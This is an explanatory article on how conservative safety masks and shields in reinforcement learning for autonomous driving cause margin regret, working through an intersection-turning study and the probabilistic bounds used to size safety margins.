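# Regret from conservative safety margins: why safety-masked reinforcement learning policies can end up suboptimal

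## Masks, margins and regret: the background

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. When a bad trial could hurt someone, engineers often add a component that predicts what will happen and removes actions that look dangerous. This component can also remove harmless actions. For example, it might prevent a car from turning left across oncoming traffic even when the gap is long enough to turn safely.

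Suppose the turn takes four seconds and only one car is approaching. The prediction module, which forecasts the movements of other road users and estimates the uncertainty of each forecast, predicts that the car will arrive in six seconds, give or take 2.5 seconds. The car could therefore arrive in 3.5 seconds, so the safety check blocks the turn and the agent waits. Suppose also that the forecast was more uncertain than necessary, because given the road and the way people drive on it, the car could not have arrived in less than five seconds. The turn was therefore safe, with at least a second to spare. The 2.5 seconds are a safety margin, the extra time, distance or probability that the check requires beyond the point forecast to cover its possible error. Blocking the turn was a false block, the removal of an action that was in fact safe.

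Wrongly blocking a safe action once delays the car by a few seconds. But if the mask applies the same margin at every junction, the agent may never get to use the best safe way of driving, however long it trains. Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura raised this problem in a study of learned driving at intersections.

### The notation

Researchers usually describe the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, a model in which the chances of each next state depend only on the present state and the action taken. The symbols are the usual textbook ones, as in Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* (2026):

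- $s$, the state: whatever matters for what happens next, such as the positions and speeds of both cars.
- $a$, the action: turn, creep forward or wait.
- $r(s,a)$, the reward: a number for each step, for instance minus one for every second of delay.
- $\pi(a \mid s)$, the policy: the probability that the agent chooses $a$ in state $s$.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor: a number between 0 and 1, so that a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as one now.
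- $V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \mid s_0 = s\right]$, the value: the expected return, or discounted sum of rewards, from $s$ onwards under policy $\pi$.
- $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the action value: the same expectation when the first action is $a$ and $\pi$ chooses all the later ones.

A star marks the optimum over all policies, so $V^*(s)$ is the highest value any policy can achieve from $s$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away still counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The value of an action therefore depends heavily on which actions the agent can take afterwards.

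### Removing actions before the choice, or correcting them after it

An action mask removes the actions judged unsafe in the current state before the agent chooses. The removal is temporary: as Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon put it in *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a mask disables actions state by state without deleting them from the agent's repertoire. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the safety check as a function $\varphi(s,a)$ that equals 1 if the check has verified the action as safe and 0 otherwise. The masked policy is then

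$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \varphi(s,a')\,\pi(a' \mid s)}.$$

The numerator sets the probability of every unverified action to zero, and the denominator scales up the rest so they sum to one. If the waiting car's policy gives 0.7 to turning, 0.2 to creeping and 0.1 to waiting, and the mask removes the turn, creeping rises to two thirds and waiting to one third.

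The formula fails if the mask removes every action. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) adds a default policy for this case. Such a fallback policy takes over when no proposed or available action passes the safety check, for example by braking or waiting. Delavari and her co-authors describe a highway system by Krasowski and co-workers that computes the worst-case positions of surrounding vehicles and masks any lane change that would intersect them. If no safe action remains, the system switches to adaptive cruise control. Other fallbacks end the task. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) covers supervisors that must bring a vehicle to a "minimal-risk condition" in finite time and keep it safe on the way.

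A safety filter, or shield, acts after the agent proposes an action, either letting it through or replacing it. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) divides every such filter into a monitor that assesses the proposed action, a fallback policy, and an intervention rule for when and how to override. The replacement need not come from the fallback policy. Krasowski and her co-authors distinguish action replacement, which substitutes some verified action, from action projection, which picks the verified action closest to the proposal. Projection suits steering angles but makes little sense for a choice between turning and waiting, where "closest" has no obvious meaning.

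Papers use the term "shield" inconsistently. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), which introduced shields to reinforcement learning, describes two kinds. A "preemptive" shield, which others call a mask, gives the agent a list of safe actions, while a "post-posed" shield corrects the agent's choice. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) instead uses "pre-shield" for a shield that operates during training and "post-shield" for one that engineers add after training.

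Whether the safety check comes before or after the agent chooses an action need not change the best achievable return. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows how to convert a filter into a mask that allows exactly the choices the filter would have left unchanged. If the filter's replacements also come from these allowed choices, both devices confine the agent to the same behaviour, so the best policy earns the same return under either. What the agent learns during training can still differ considerably.

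### Why the check has to look further than the next state

An action can be a fatal mistake even if the next state is harmless. Suppose the waiting car creeps forward and stops with its nose in the oncoming lane and another vehicle close behind it. Nothing has hit it yet, but it can no longer back out, and avoiding a collision now depends on whether another driver brakes in time. Alshiekh and co-workers give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge, when no sensor could yet register that something is wrong.

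Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in up to two litres a second, the outflow may fall to zero, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. Opening it can therefore add six litres before it can be closed again. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, although a tank at 94 litres cannot overflow in the next second.

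Shperberg and colleagues make the same point with a chain of states in which every available action leads one step closer to disaster. The mistake is the action that leads into the chain, even though the last action before the disaster looks like the cause. Once the agent is in the chain, no choice can prevent the outcome.

Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the failure set, the states that must never occur, such as collisions. A state is safe if the agent can avoid $\mathcal{F}$ indefinitely from it. A state outside $\mathcal{F}$ can therefore still be unsafe. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has not hit anything but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. A set of states $\Omega$ is *controlled-invariant* if, from every state in it, the agent has at least one action after which all possible next states also lie in $\Omega$. An agent that starts in such a set can stay there for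 ever, so it can stay safe if the set contains no failure states. The largest controlled-invariant set without failure states, $\Omega^*$, contains every state from which the agent can stay safe indefinitely. Control theorists call it the maximal safe set or viability kernel. Alshiekh's group uses the game-solving term "winning region", meaning the states from which the agent can win whatever the environment does.

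When the states are few, finding $\Omega^*$ is straightforward. Start with all states outside $\mathcal{F}$. Strike out each state in which every action might lead outside the remaining set. Repeat until no more states drop out. The safe actions in a state are then

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s) = \{a : \text{every possible next state after } a \text{ lies in } \Omega^*\}.$$

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) uses this definition and proves that the policies confined to $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}$ form the largest class that never fails from any state in $\Omega^*$. The best safe policy is the one with the highest expected return in that class.

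The exact calculation is rarely feasible for real machines. Hsu and co-authors put the practical limit of the standard numerical method at about six continuous state variables, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. Engineers therefore use a smaller safe set that they can verify. One common method simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy and accepts the action only if the fallback reaches a known safe condition, such as standstill, within a fixed time. A poor fallback often fails this test, so the filter blocks actions that would pass with a better one. The filter would therefore block some safe actions even with a perfect forecast of other road users.

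Shielding is harder when the requirement allows a small probability of failure, as many practical requirements do. Heck and colleagues give an example in which the agent moves to one of two states with equal probability. Each state has a harmless action and a fatal one that is certain to end in failure, and the requirement caps the probability of failure at 0.5. A policy may therefore take the fatal action in one state but not in both. The shield sees only the state the agent reached, so to guarantee the requirement it must forbid the fatal action in at least one state. This rules out a safe policy that takes the fatal action only in that state. Heck and colleagues prove that, in general, no shield for such a requirement can guarantee safety and permit every safe policy. If the designer ignores the reward when choosing what to forbid, the shield may rule out the best safe policy.

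### Two losses that look alike

Refusing actions lowers return in two ways. The first is the loss of return from refusing actions that really are dangerous. If the reward counts only travel time, an unrestricted agent will squeeze through tight gaps and sometimes crash, while a safe agent has to give up the seconds this saves. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) notes that, in general, the best solution under a safety constraint may earn less than unconstrained learning, because the agent must obey the constraint while it collects reward.

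Margin regret is the return given up by refusing actions that were safe. Krasowski and colleagues build the possibility into their definitions. The actions that a check can verify are a subset of the safe actions, since a sound check may reject a safe action but never accepts a dangerous one. From a starting state $s_0$, the two losses are

$$\text{cost of safety} = V^*(s_0) - V^*_{\text{safe}}(s_0),$$

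$$\text{margin regret} = V^*_{\text{safe}}(s_0) - V^*_{\text{mask}}(s_0),$$

where $V^*_{\text{safe}}$ is the value of the best safe policy and $V^*_{\text{mask}}$ that of the best policy the mask permits.

In a task where the best unrestricted policy earns 100, the best safe policy 90, and the best policy under the mask 75, the cost of safety is 10 and the margin regret is 15. Better forecasts or a more exact calculation of the safe set can recover some of the 15, but not the 10, because no safe policy earns more than 90. Comparing only the masked agent with the unrestricted one shows a gap of 25, which would be the same if the cost of safety were 24 and the margin regret 1. In that case, a better prediction module could recover at most 1.

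The middle figure is hard to obtain. Oh and colleagues treat the best safe policy as an "oracle" benchmark that no practical algorithm can compute. The figure of 75 is for the best policy the mask permits, but a training run may well stop at 70. That five-point gap comes from incomplete learning, and a smaller margin would not necessarily close it.

A mask with more false blocks does not necessarily have higher margin regret. It can remove hundreds of safe actions without reducing the achievable return if the best safe policy never uses them, while a single false block at the only exit from a car park may eliminate nearly all of the return. A mask can also wrongly permit dangerous actions. If the best safe policy earns 90, the best permitted policy may then earn 95, giving a margin regret of minus 5. The higher return in this case reflects a safety failure.

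Large margin regret is familiar from practice. A robot that never moves is safe among stationary obstacles, but Hsu and colleagues note that some customers may return it because it does nothing. They also describe prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp after failing to find a merge they could verify as safe on a moderately busy highway. In simulation, the designer can set the degree of caution directly. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that computes the risk of every action in every state and gives the agent a mask at each step. In a grid world with lava, agents trained with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, and the threshold determined how far from the lava they had to stay.

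Cumulative regret is the total shortfall from the best safe policy over all rounds of learning, so it includes errors the agent makes while it is still learning. Margin regret compares the best policies available after learning ends. Recovery regret covers only the value lost in states where a fallback policy takes over from the learned one. Hindsight regret compares the action taken with the best action given what others actually did, which nobody could have known for certain beforehand.

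## The intersection study that raised the problem

The question of how much a cautious predictor hurts a learning agent's performance arose from an attempt to teach a car to turn at an intersection without traffic lights. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019) wanted the car to learn by trial and error without crashing during training. They presented the work at a robotics conference in 2018, and Isele's doctoral dissertation, *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning On Mobile Robots* (2018), describes it at greater length.

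A car with a good predictor can already get through an intersection by forecasting everyone's path, waiting if a collision looks possible, and otherwise going. Isele objects that this rule uses the same acceleration and safety buffer everywhere. In heavy traffic, a human driver may take a gap with only a few metres to spare because the next one may not come for a long time. On a quiet road, the same driver would let the one approaching car pass and lose almost no time.

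The researchers wanted the agent to learn this kind of judgement while the predictor ruled out anything dangerous. They call a policy safe if its probability of bringing the car into a dangerous state at any point in a crossing is below a chosen limit $\delta$. Every policy the agent tries during training has to meet that standard, including the first. A penalty for collisions would not be enough, because the agent would have to collide to learn from it.

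### From sensor readings to a mask

The car's perception system sends the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles to a deep Q-network and the prediction module. The deep Q-network is a neural network that estimates the action value $Q(s,a)$ of each of four actions: wait, or go at 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 metres per second squared. Once the car goes, it holds the chosen acceleration until it reaches its target speed. The prediction module determines which of the three accelerations the network may choose.

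The module forecasts where every other vehicle will be if it keeps its current speed. It surrounds each forecast position with a region where the vehicle might actually be. The region allows 2 metres for detection error and widens with every time step. The researchers fitted this widening to recorded errors of constant-speed forecasts, aiming to cover six standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely errors spread around their average). The fitted curve is quadratic, which makes sense for drivers who speed up or brake. A driver who accelerates at a steady 2 metres per second squared is 1 metre ahead of a constant-speed forecast after one second and 25 metres ahead after five.

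The module also forecasts the learning car's own path under each acceleration. The predicted region is narrower than for other vehicles because the car's plan is known. The module checks each time step until the turn is complete, and the mask removes the acceleration if the car's region overlaps another vehicle's at any step. If the mask removes all three accelerations, the car waits. This fallback works here because a car stopped at the edge of the intersection can safely stay there.

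False blocks arise easily under this scheme. Suppose an oncoming car is 80 metres away, travelling at the simulation's speed limit of 30 miles per hour (13.4 metres per second). The turn takes five seconds, roughly the time Isele measured for human drivers entering an intersection from a standstill. At constant speed, the oncoming car will still be 13 metres away from the crossing point when the turn ends. If its region by then reaches 25 metres ahead of its forecast position, the regions overlap and the mask blocks the turn. The driver would have to speed up to about 42 miles per hour to arrive before the turn ended. Few drivers would do that, but the margin is the same for all of them because it depends only on how far into the future the forecast extends.

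### What makes the check affordable

An exact check would have to consider every sequence of actions the vehicles might take until the turn is complete. If the vehicles together can take $|A|$ combinations of actions in each step, and the forecast has $H$ steps, there are $|A|^H$ possible sequences. Isele reduces this number with two assumptions. The first is that each vehicle commits to one high-level action for the whole forecast, such as driving straight on, and makes only small corrections. The second is that each vehicle has only one plausible high-level action, which in the experiments is to keep its current speed.

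The table shows the effect for three vehicles with four possible actions each, over 25 steps (five seconds).

| What the check considers | Growth of the cost | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence of low-level actions | $\lvert A\rvert^H$ | $64^{25}$, about $10^{45}$ |
| Every combination of high-level actions, one per vehicle | $\lvert A_{\text{high}}\rvert \times H$ | $64 \times 25 = 1{,}600$ |
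| A single forecast for each of $m$ vehicles | $m \times H$ | $3 \times 25 = 75$ |

Committing to a high-level action makes the amount of computation grow linearly with the length of the forecast. The computation still grows exponentially with the number of vehicles until the module selects one forecast for each vehicle.

This check takes less computation, but the forecast vehicles hardly react to one another. A real driver who sees a car pull out will usually slow down. The margin around the forecast has to cover any such reaction, as well as sensor noise and the driver's unknown plans. If an approaching car is about to turn off the road, the module still forecasts it driving straight on, and may block a safe departure until the car has visibly slowed or turned.

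The assumptions also exclude adversaries, such as a driver who speeds up to close a gap. Isele acknowledges that the resulting guarantees are weaker than those of some earlier methods, but argues that those methods cope poorly with noisy sensors or with several vehicles at once.

### The guarantee, worked through

The guarantee rests on Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can fall far from its average. For a quantity $X$ with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$,

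$$P\left(|X-\mu| \ge c\,\sigma\right) \le \frac{1}{c^2}.$$

For any distribution, then, $X$ lies three or more standard deviations from its average at most one time in nine. The researchers apply the inequality to a vehicle's largest deviation from its forecast over all time steps. They could not use the much tighter limits for the normal, bell-shaped distribution, because the largest of several deviations is not normally distributed even when each one is.

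The bound holds for the largest deviation if $\sigma$ is the root-mean-square size of that deviation. If $\sigma$ is the spread at a single time step, the bound covers only that step, and extending it to the whole path can multiply it by as much as $H$.

Only early arrivals matter, since a vehicle that arrives later than forecast poses no danger to a car turning in front of it. The researchers therefore halve the bound to $1/(2c^2)$. This is justified if the errors are symmetric, meaning that vehicles run ahead of the forecast as often and as far as they fall behind it. Without symmetry, the best bound that holds for every distribution is $1/(1+c^2)$, which is only slightly tighter than the original.

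Suppose nine drivers in ten are a third of a standard deviation behind the forecast, and the tenth is three standard deviations ahead. The errors average zero and have the right standard deviation, but 10% of drivers are three standard deviations ahead, while the halved bound allows only 5.6%. Real traffic could look like this if most drivers slow down near an intersection and a few speed up to get through.

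The next step gives other drivers credit for wanting to avoid a crash. Isele splits the measured spread of a vehicle's path, $\sigma_M$, into a part the driver controls, $\sigma_c$, and random noise, $\sigma_n$, with $\sigma_M^2 = \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_n^2$. In the dissertation's example these are 5, 4 and 3 metres. The margin is three measured deviations, or 15 metres, and the driver moves away from danger by two control deviations, or 8 metres. To carry the vehicle out of its margin, noise has to push it 23 metres the wrong way. Measured in noise deviations, that is

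$$\vartheta_n = \frac{3 + 2 \times 0.8}{0.6} = \frac{4.6}{0.6} \approx 7.67,$$

where 0.8 and 0.6 are the control and noise deviations as fractions of the measured one. (Isele gives 7.6.) The halved bound is then $1/(2 \times 7.67^2)$, or about 0.85% per vehicle. If the driver did not react at all, noise would have to cover only the 15 metres, or five noise deviations, and the bound would rise to 2%.

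With $m$ vehicles nearby, the chance that at least one leaves its margin is no more than the sum of the separate chances. This is the union bound, and it turns the safety requirement into

$$\frac{m}{2\vartheta_n^2} < \delta.$$

With four vehicles, the figure is 3.4%. Lowering it to 1% would require a $\vartheta_n$ of about 14.1, which would widen the margin from 15 metres to about 34. The guarantee therefore requires the widest margins in busy traffic, where the gaps are shortest.

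These percentages are upper limits, and the true rates are probably much lower. At six standard deviations, which the researchers aimed for in their experiments, the halved bound is 1.4%, but normally distributed errors would be that large in the dangerous direction only about once in a billion times. A vehicle that leaves its margin also won't necessarily cause a collision, because the learning car might avoid it, and the calculation doesn't account for that. Other ways of sizing a margin make better use of what engineers know about the errors.

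### Training without collisions

The researchers trained their networks in Sumo, an open-source traffic simulator whose cars follow a standard model of human driving with random imperfections. Each crossing began from a standstill, and the simulation advanced in steps of 0.2 seconds. The learning car could detect traffic up to 100 metres away in either direction. The researchers trained each network on 20,000 crossings and collected test results over 1,000 trials.

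One network learned to disturb other drivers as little as possible. It earned 1 point for getting through and lost 0.1 for every time step in which another vehicle braked. Other networks learned to keep their distance. If $d$ is the closest the car came to another vehicle, in metres, their reward was

$$r = \begin{cases} 0.1\,(d-10) & \text{if the car crossed in time,} \\ z & \text{if it ran out of time.} \end{cases}$$

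The value of $d$ could not exceed 50, and the researchers tried timeout penalties $z$ of −1, −5 and −10. A crossing with 15 metres to spare earned 0.5 points, and one with 50 metres earned 4.

The penalty for running out of time determines how long the car should wait for a better gap. Suppose the car can take a 15-metre gap now or wait for a 50-metre one, which arrives in time with probability $p$. If it doesn't arrive, the car receives the penalty $z$. Ignoring discounting, waiting is better when $4p + z(1-p) > 0.5$. With a penalty of −1, $p$ has to exceed 0.3, and with −10 it has to exceed 0.75. Training increased the number of timeouts, and Isele found that the size of the increase depended on the penalty. Very large penalties could disrupt learning.

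No collisions occurred during training. A run of 20,000 crossings without a collision suggests an average collision rate below about 0.015% if the crossings were independent. The simulated drivers also brake for the learning car, which accounts for part of this result. Among the networks that learned to keep their distance, the one with the penalty of −1 at first had many crossings that came within 10 metres of another vehicle. That cluster disappeared after about 7,000 trials, and the closest distance was around 20 metres in more of the crossings.

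The two objectives led to different driving. A car stays farthest from other cars by pulling out into the middle of a gap, but the next driver has to brake less if it pulls out at the front, close behind the car that has just passed. The distance networks greatly increased the average clearance, while the braking network increased it only modestly but caused less braking. In light traffic, the distance network often waited briefly after the mask had permitted it to go. In denser traffic, it was more likely to leave at the first opportunity. This pattern was close to the judgement the researchers had hoped for.

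They also compared the networks with a rule-based agent that used the same predictions, and varied its safety margin. A rule that left at the first permitted moment would always pull out close behind a passing car, so Isele made the comparison fairer by having the agent pick a random permitted departure time. With a wider margin, this agent performed much worse than the learned networks. This is evidence against applying more caution everywhere, although a rule that aimed for the middle of each gap would have been a stronger baseline.

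The dissertation also tests a change in traffic density. A network first trained in light traffic, where the probability of a new vehicle appearing in each lane was 0.1 per second, and then continued training at 0.15. It started with much better performance than a network trained only in the denser traffic, and again there were no collisions.

Finally, the researchers ran a distance network, trained entirely in simulation, on a real car making a left turn at a T-junction in Mountain View, California. The car tracked other vehicles with six laser scanners and three radars. Isele gives no collision rates or crossing times for the real car, so the test is evidence that the system can run on a vehicle, but gives little information about how efficiently it drives one.

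### Why the regret went unmeasured

Because the mask removes some safe actions, Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura conclude that the learned policies are "possibly suboptimal". The two open problems they name are building more sophisticated prediction modules and providing "a more careful characterization of the regret associated with them".

Their experiments could not show how large that regret was. Every agent they tested, learned or rule-based, chose among the actions the prediction module allowed, so comparing the agents shows only how well each one used those actions. To measure margin regret, the researchers would have needed to compare the agents with the best safe policy for the same traffic, or at least with an agent that had a more accurate mask.

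The timing of the trials also hid the loss. Each trial allowed 20 seconds, but the clock started only when the predictor first permitted a safe action. The researchers chose this rule so that a safe crossing would always be possible in the time allowed. In the same traffic, an accurate predictor might permit a turn after 3 seconds and a cautious one after 40. If each car leaves two seconds after its clock starts, both trials record a prompt crossing. The results omit the extra 37 seconds of waiting, and such delays can grow steeply with the margin.

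The rewards would not have reflected most of this delay anyway. Neither penalises each second of waiting, so time affects the reward only when it runs out. The distance reward also favours wide gaps, so a mask that removes narrow ones rules out little that this agent would have chosen. An agent trained to cross quickly would probably have lost much more under the same mask.

An earlier study from the same group, *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Isele, Rahimi and colleagues, 2017), comes closer to measuring margin regret. It compared unmasked networks with a rule based on time to collision, the time until two vehicles would meet if they kept their speed. For each type of intersection, the researchers set the rule's threshold to the lowest value that avoided all collisions. At a busy six-lane crossing, the rule succeeded within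 20 seconds in only 39.2% of trials, compared with 98.46% for the best network. But that network collided in 0.84% of trials, so the gap includes both margin regret and the success given up to avoid collisions.

The comparison is cleaner for their single-lane left turn, where neither the rule nor one of the networks had a collision in 10,000 trials. The network averaged 5.26 seconds per turn and the rule 6.97, so the rule's caution added about 1.7 seconds with no fewer collisions. Isele and colleagues attribute much of the rule's delay on wider roads to its single threshold. A margin large enough for distant lanes is too large for near ones, so the rule often waits until the road is completely clear.

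Mokhtari and Wagner (2021), in *Safe Deep Q-Network for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection*, adapted the masking design to a left turn through crowds of pedestrians. A neural network predicts where each pedestrian will be half a second later, and the car brakes fully if its chosen action would bring it within half a metre of a pedestrian. They tested agents with and without this check in 200 trials each, with a 45-second limit. With raw, noisy observations, the check reduced collisions from 6% of trials to none and raised the average crossing time from 24.6 to 30.1 seconds. When a second network first corrected the observations, the check reduced collisions from 4% to none and raised the average time from 25.3 to 28.1 seconds.

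Better information halved the delay that came with the check, from 5.6 to 2.8 seconds. It is unclear how much of the remaining delay is margin regret, because the faster, unchecked agent was still hitting pedestrians.

Delavari and colleagues cite the 2018 study as an example of practical prediction-based masking, but note that its guarantees are only probabilistic. Other researchers have focused on making the constraint itself less blunt. In *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues, including Nakhaei and Fujimura, replaced the overlap test with a calculated probability. For each action, their algorithm calculates the probability of never colliding if the car behaves as safely as possible from then on. The mask keeps the actions whose probability exceeds a threshold such as 0.99.

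This calculation accounts for what the car can still do later, so it can permit actions that a single fixed forecast would block. It needs a model of how other road users move. Bouton and colleagues advise making that model conservative, which restores some of the safety margin.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, report that fixed conservative constraints can still make vehicles brake too early and yield too much at intersections without signals. Their safety filter adjusts its strictness to the agent's uncertainty. They estimate that uncertainty from the spread of the returns that several networks predict and from the disagreement between those networks.

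## How prediction error becomes a safety margin

To turn a forecast into a margin, an engineer needs to know how wrong such forecasts tend to be, and has to decide how often a failure is tolerable. Suppose the prediction module forecasts where an oncoming car will be when a turn ends. Its errors average zero and have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 3 metres, the figure for random noise in the worked example from *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*. The engineer accepts a 1% chance that the car will be further ahead than the margin covers. The margin $d$ is then the shortest distance for which

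$$P(\text{the car is at least } d \text{ ahead of its forecast}) \le 0.01.$$

Writing $d = c\,\sigma$ reduces the problem to finding $c$, the number of standard deviations. The value of $c$ depends on the shape the engineer assumes for the error distribution.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, $c$ is 2.33 and the margin is 7.0 metres. If the engineer knows only the mean and variance, the best available limit is Cantelli's inequality, the earlier bound of $1/(1+c^2)$. Setting this bound to 1% gives $c = \sqrt{99} \approx 9.95$ and a margin of 29.8 metres.

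Intermediate assumptions about the distribution's shape can tighten the bound. Wang, Jasour and Williams (2020), in *Non-Gaussian Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Vehicles under Agent Uncertainty*, recommend the tightest inequality whose conditions hold. If the distribution has a single peak, the Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality cuts Cantelli's bound to four ninths of its value. If the distribution is also symmetric, Gauss's inequality is tighter still. The halved Chebyshev bound from the intersection study requires symmetry but not a single peak.

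The last column of the table repeats the calculation for five vehicles. The union bound splits the 1% equally, leaving 0.2% for each.

| Assumption about the errors | Chance of an error above $c\,\sigma$ | One vehicle (1%) | Five vehicles (0.2% each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | exact value | 2.33 deviations, 7.0 m | 2.88 deviations, 8.6 m |
| Single peak, symmetric (Gauss) | $2/(9c^2)$ | 4.71 deviations, 14.1 m | 10.5 deviations, 31.6 m |
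| Single peak (Vysochanskij–Petunin) | $4/(9(1+c^2))$ | 6.59 deviations, 19.8 m | 14.9 deviations, 44.6 m |
| Symmetric (halved Chebyshev) | $1/(2c^2)$ | 7.07 deviations, 21.2 m | 15.8 deviations, 47.4 m |
| Mean and variance only (Cantelli) | $1/(1+c^2)$ | 9.95 deviations, 29.8 m | 22.3 deviations, 67.0 m |

The difference between the rows is the extra margin needed when the shape of the error distribution is unknown. For five vehicles, the top and bottom rows differ by 58 metres. A car travelling at 13.4 metres per second, the speed limit in the intersection simulations, covers that distance in 4.4 seconds. A turn that takes five seconds would need a gap in traffic of about 5.6 seconds under the normal distribution and 10 seconds under Cantelli's inequality.

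Cantelli's margin is this wide because it has to cover distributions as lopsided as the earlier example, in which nine drivers were slightly behind the forecast and a tenth was far ahead. Wang and colleagues note that the inequality is often exact only for discrete distributions like this one.

The top row has the opposite weakness, because it is safe only if the normal distribution holds in the far tail, where there is little data to check it. A thousand recorded approaches contain about ten errors beyond the 1% point and two beyond the 0.2% point. The standard deviation is also an estimate. If an engineer calculates a standard deviation of 3 metres from 25 normally distributed errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true value is about 3.9 metres. Using that bound raises the margin from 7.0 metres to 9.2. *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning with Multimodal Environmental Uncertainty*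 (2025) adds a correction of this kind when the planner learns means and variances from samples.

### Forecasts with more than one outcome

Many current predictors output a mixture of distributions, for example one for drivers who turn off and another for drivers who continue. Suppose half the drivers slow down to turn and end up an average of 20 metres behind the rest, and the positions within each group have a standard deviation of 1 metre. Treated as a single distribution, the mixture has a standard deviation of about 10 metres. Cantelli's inequality then puts the 1% limit 110 metres ahead of the slower group's average position. Applying the inequality to each group separately and weighting the results lowers the limit to about 27 metres.

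Wang and colleagues prove that the separate calculation is never worse and almost always better. They also tested whether it helps to know that a vehicle's position has limits. In 100 simulated U-turns, they planned with ordinary mixtures of normal distributions and with versions cut off at two standard deviations, at ten levels of permitted risk. With the cut-off versions, the planner found a path more often, and its paths scored better on its objective. When both versions had the same means and covariances, the cut-off version still allowed a less cautious path, so the improvement came from information about the tails.

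### How margins compound

Errors grow with the length of the forecast. If the module knows a car's position to within 0.5 metres and its speed to within 0.6 metres per second (one standard deviation each), and the car holds its speed, the deviation after $t$ seconds is

$$\sigma_t = \sqrt{0.5^2 + (0.6\,t)^2}.$$

This is 0.8 metres after one second, 3.0 after five and 6.0 after ten. Real road users also change speed, so predictors usually add more uncertainty at every step. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, 2026) does this for pedestrians walking towards a series of waypoints.

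A planner usually has to check several vehicles at many time steps. With $m$ obstacles and $H$ steps, the union bound allows each check only $1/(mH)$ of the permitted risk, as described in *CC-VPSTO* (2024). For five vehicles over 25 steps, a total risk of 1% leaves 0.008% for each of the 125 checks. If $\sigma$ stays at 3 metres throughout, the normal margin is 11.3 metres and the Cantelli margin is 335 metres, more than three times the detection range in the intersection simulations. The intersection study avoided the sum over time by applying its bound once per vehicle, to that vehicle's largest deviation.

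Not knowing the shape of the errors therefore increases the margin the most. It multiplies the one-vehicle margin by 4.3, while going from one check to 125 multiplies the normal margin by only 1.6. Each effect also enlarges the other, because Cantelli's margin grows roughly with the square root of the number of checks, far faster than the normal margin. Together they increase the margin from 7 metres to 335.

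The union bound is loose over time because successive errors are closely related. A car that is too far ahead after 3.0 seconds will almost certainly still be too far ahead after 3.2, but the bound counts this error twice. Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, measured the effect by simulating a robot's movements along planned paths. In one setting, the true collision risk was 1.01%, but adding the risks at separate points along the path gave 22.67%, and treating the points as independent gave 20.35%. Checking more points on the same path makes both estimates worse, and the sum eventually passes 100%, although the real risk has not changed.

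If prediction errors are normally distributed, even a large overestimate of risk may add little distance to the safety margin. Janson and colleagues point out that reducing the chance of an error exceeding the margin from 0.1% to 0.01% makes a normal margin only about 20% larger. Under Cantelli's inequality, the same change more than triples the margin. Janson and colleagues add that performance can still drop drastically if the extra distance closes off a whole route.

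*Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes* (Weiss and Behl, 2025) studies racing, where a cautious estimate means a missed overtake. It compares several estimators on 446 overtakes from a Formula One simulation, using 2,000 sampled trajectories per overtake as the reference. On a scale from 0 to 1, one method that sums risks over time had an average error of 0.398, another summing method had 0.135, and a method that assumes independence had 0.450. Weiss and Behl's own estimator converts the chance of overlap at each moment into a collision rate and adds up that rate over the manoeuvre, and its average error was 0.065. The conversion is a heuristic that fitted these overtakes well, but they had not yet tested whether a car using the estimator would complete more overtakes.

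Engineers can also divide the permitted risk unequally, as long as the shares add up to no more than the total (*Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, 2026). If only one of five vehicles is close, it could receive 0.96% and the others 0.01% each. Assuming normally distributed errors, the margin for the close vehicle then falls from 8.6 metres to 7.0. The margin for each of the others rises to 11.2 metres, but they are far enough away to leave room for it. *Safe motion planning with environment uncertainty* (2023) instead limits the risk at each position along the path, because summing the risks can make every plan look infeasible. But a 1% limit at each of 25 steps guarantees only that the total stays below 25%.

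### Padding the same error more than once

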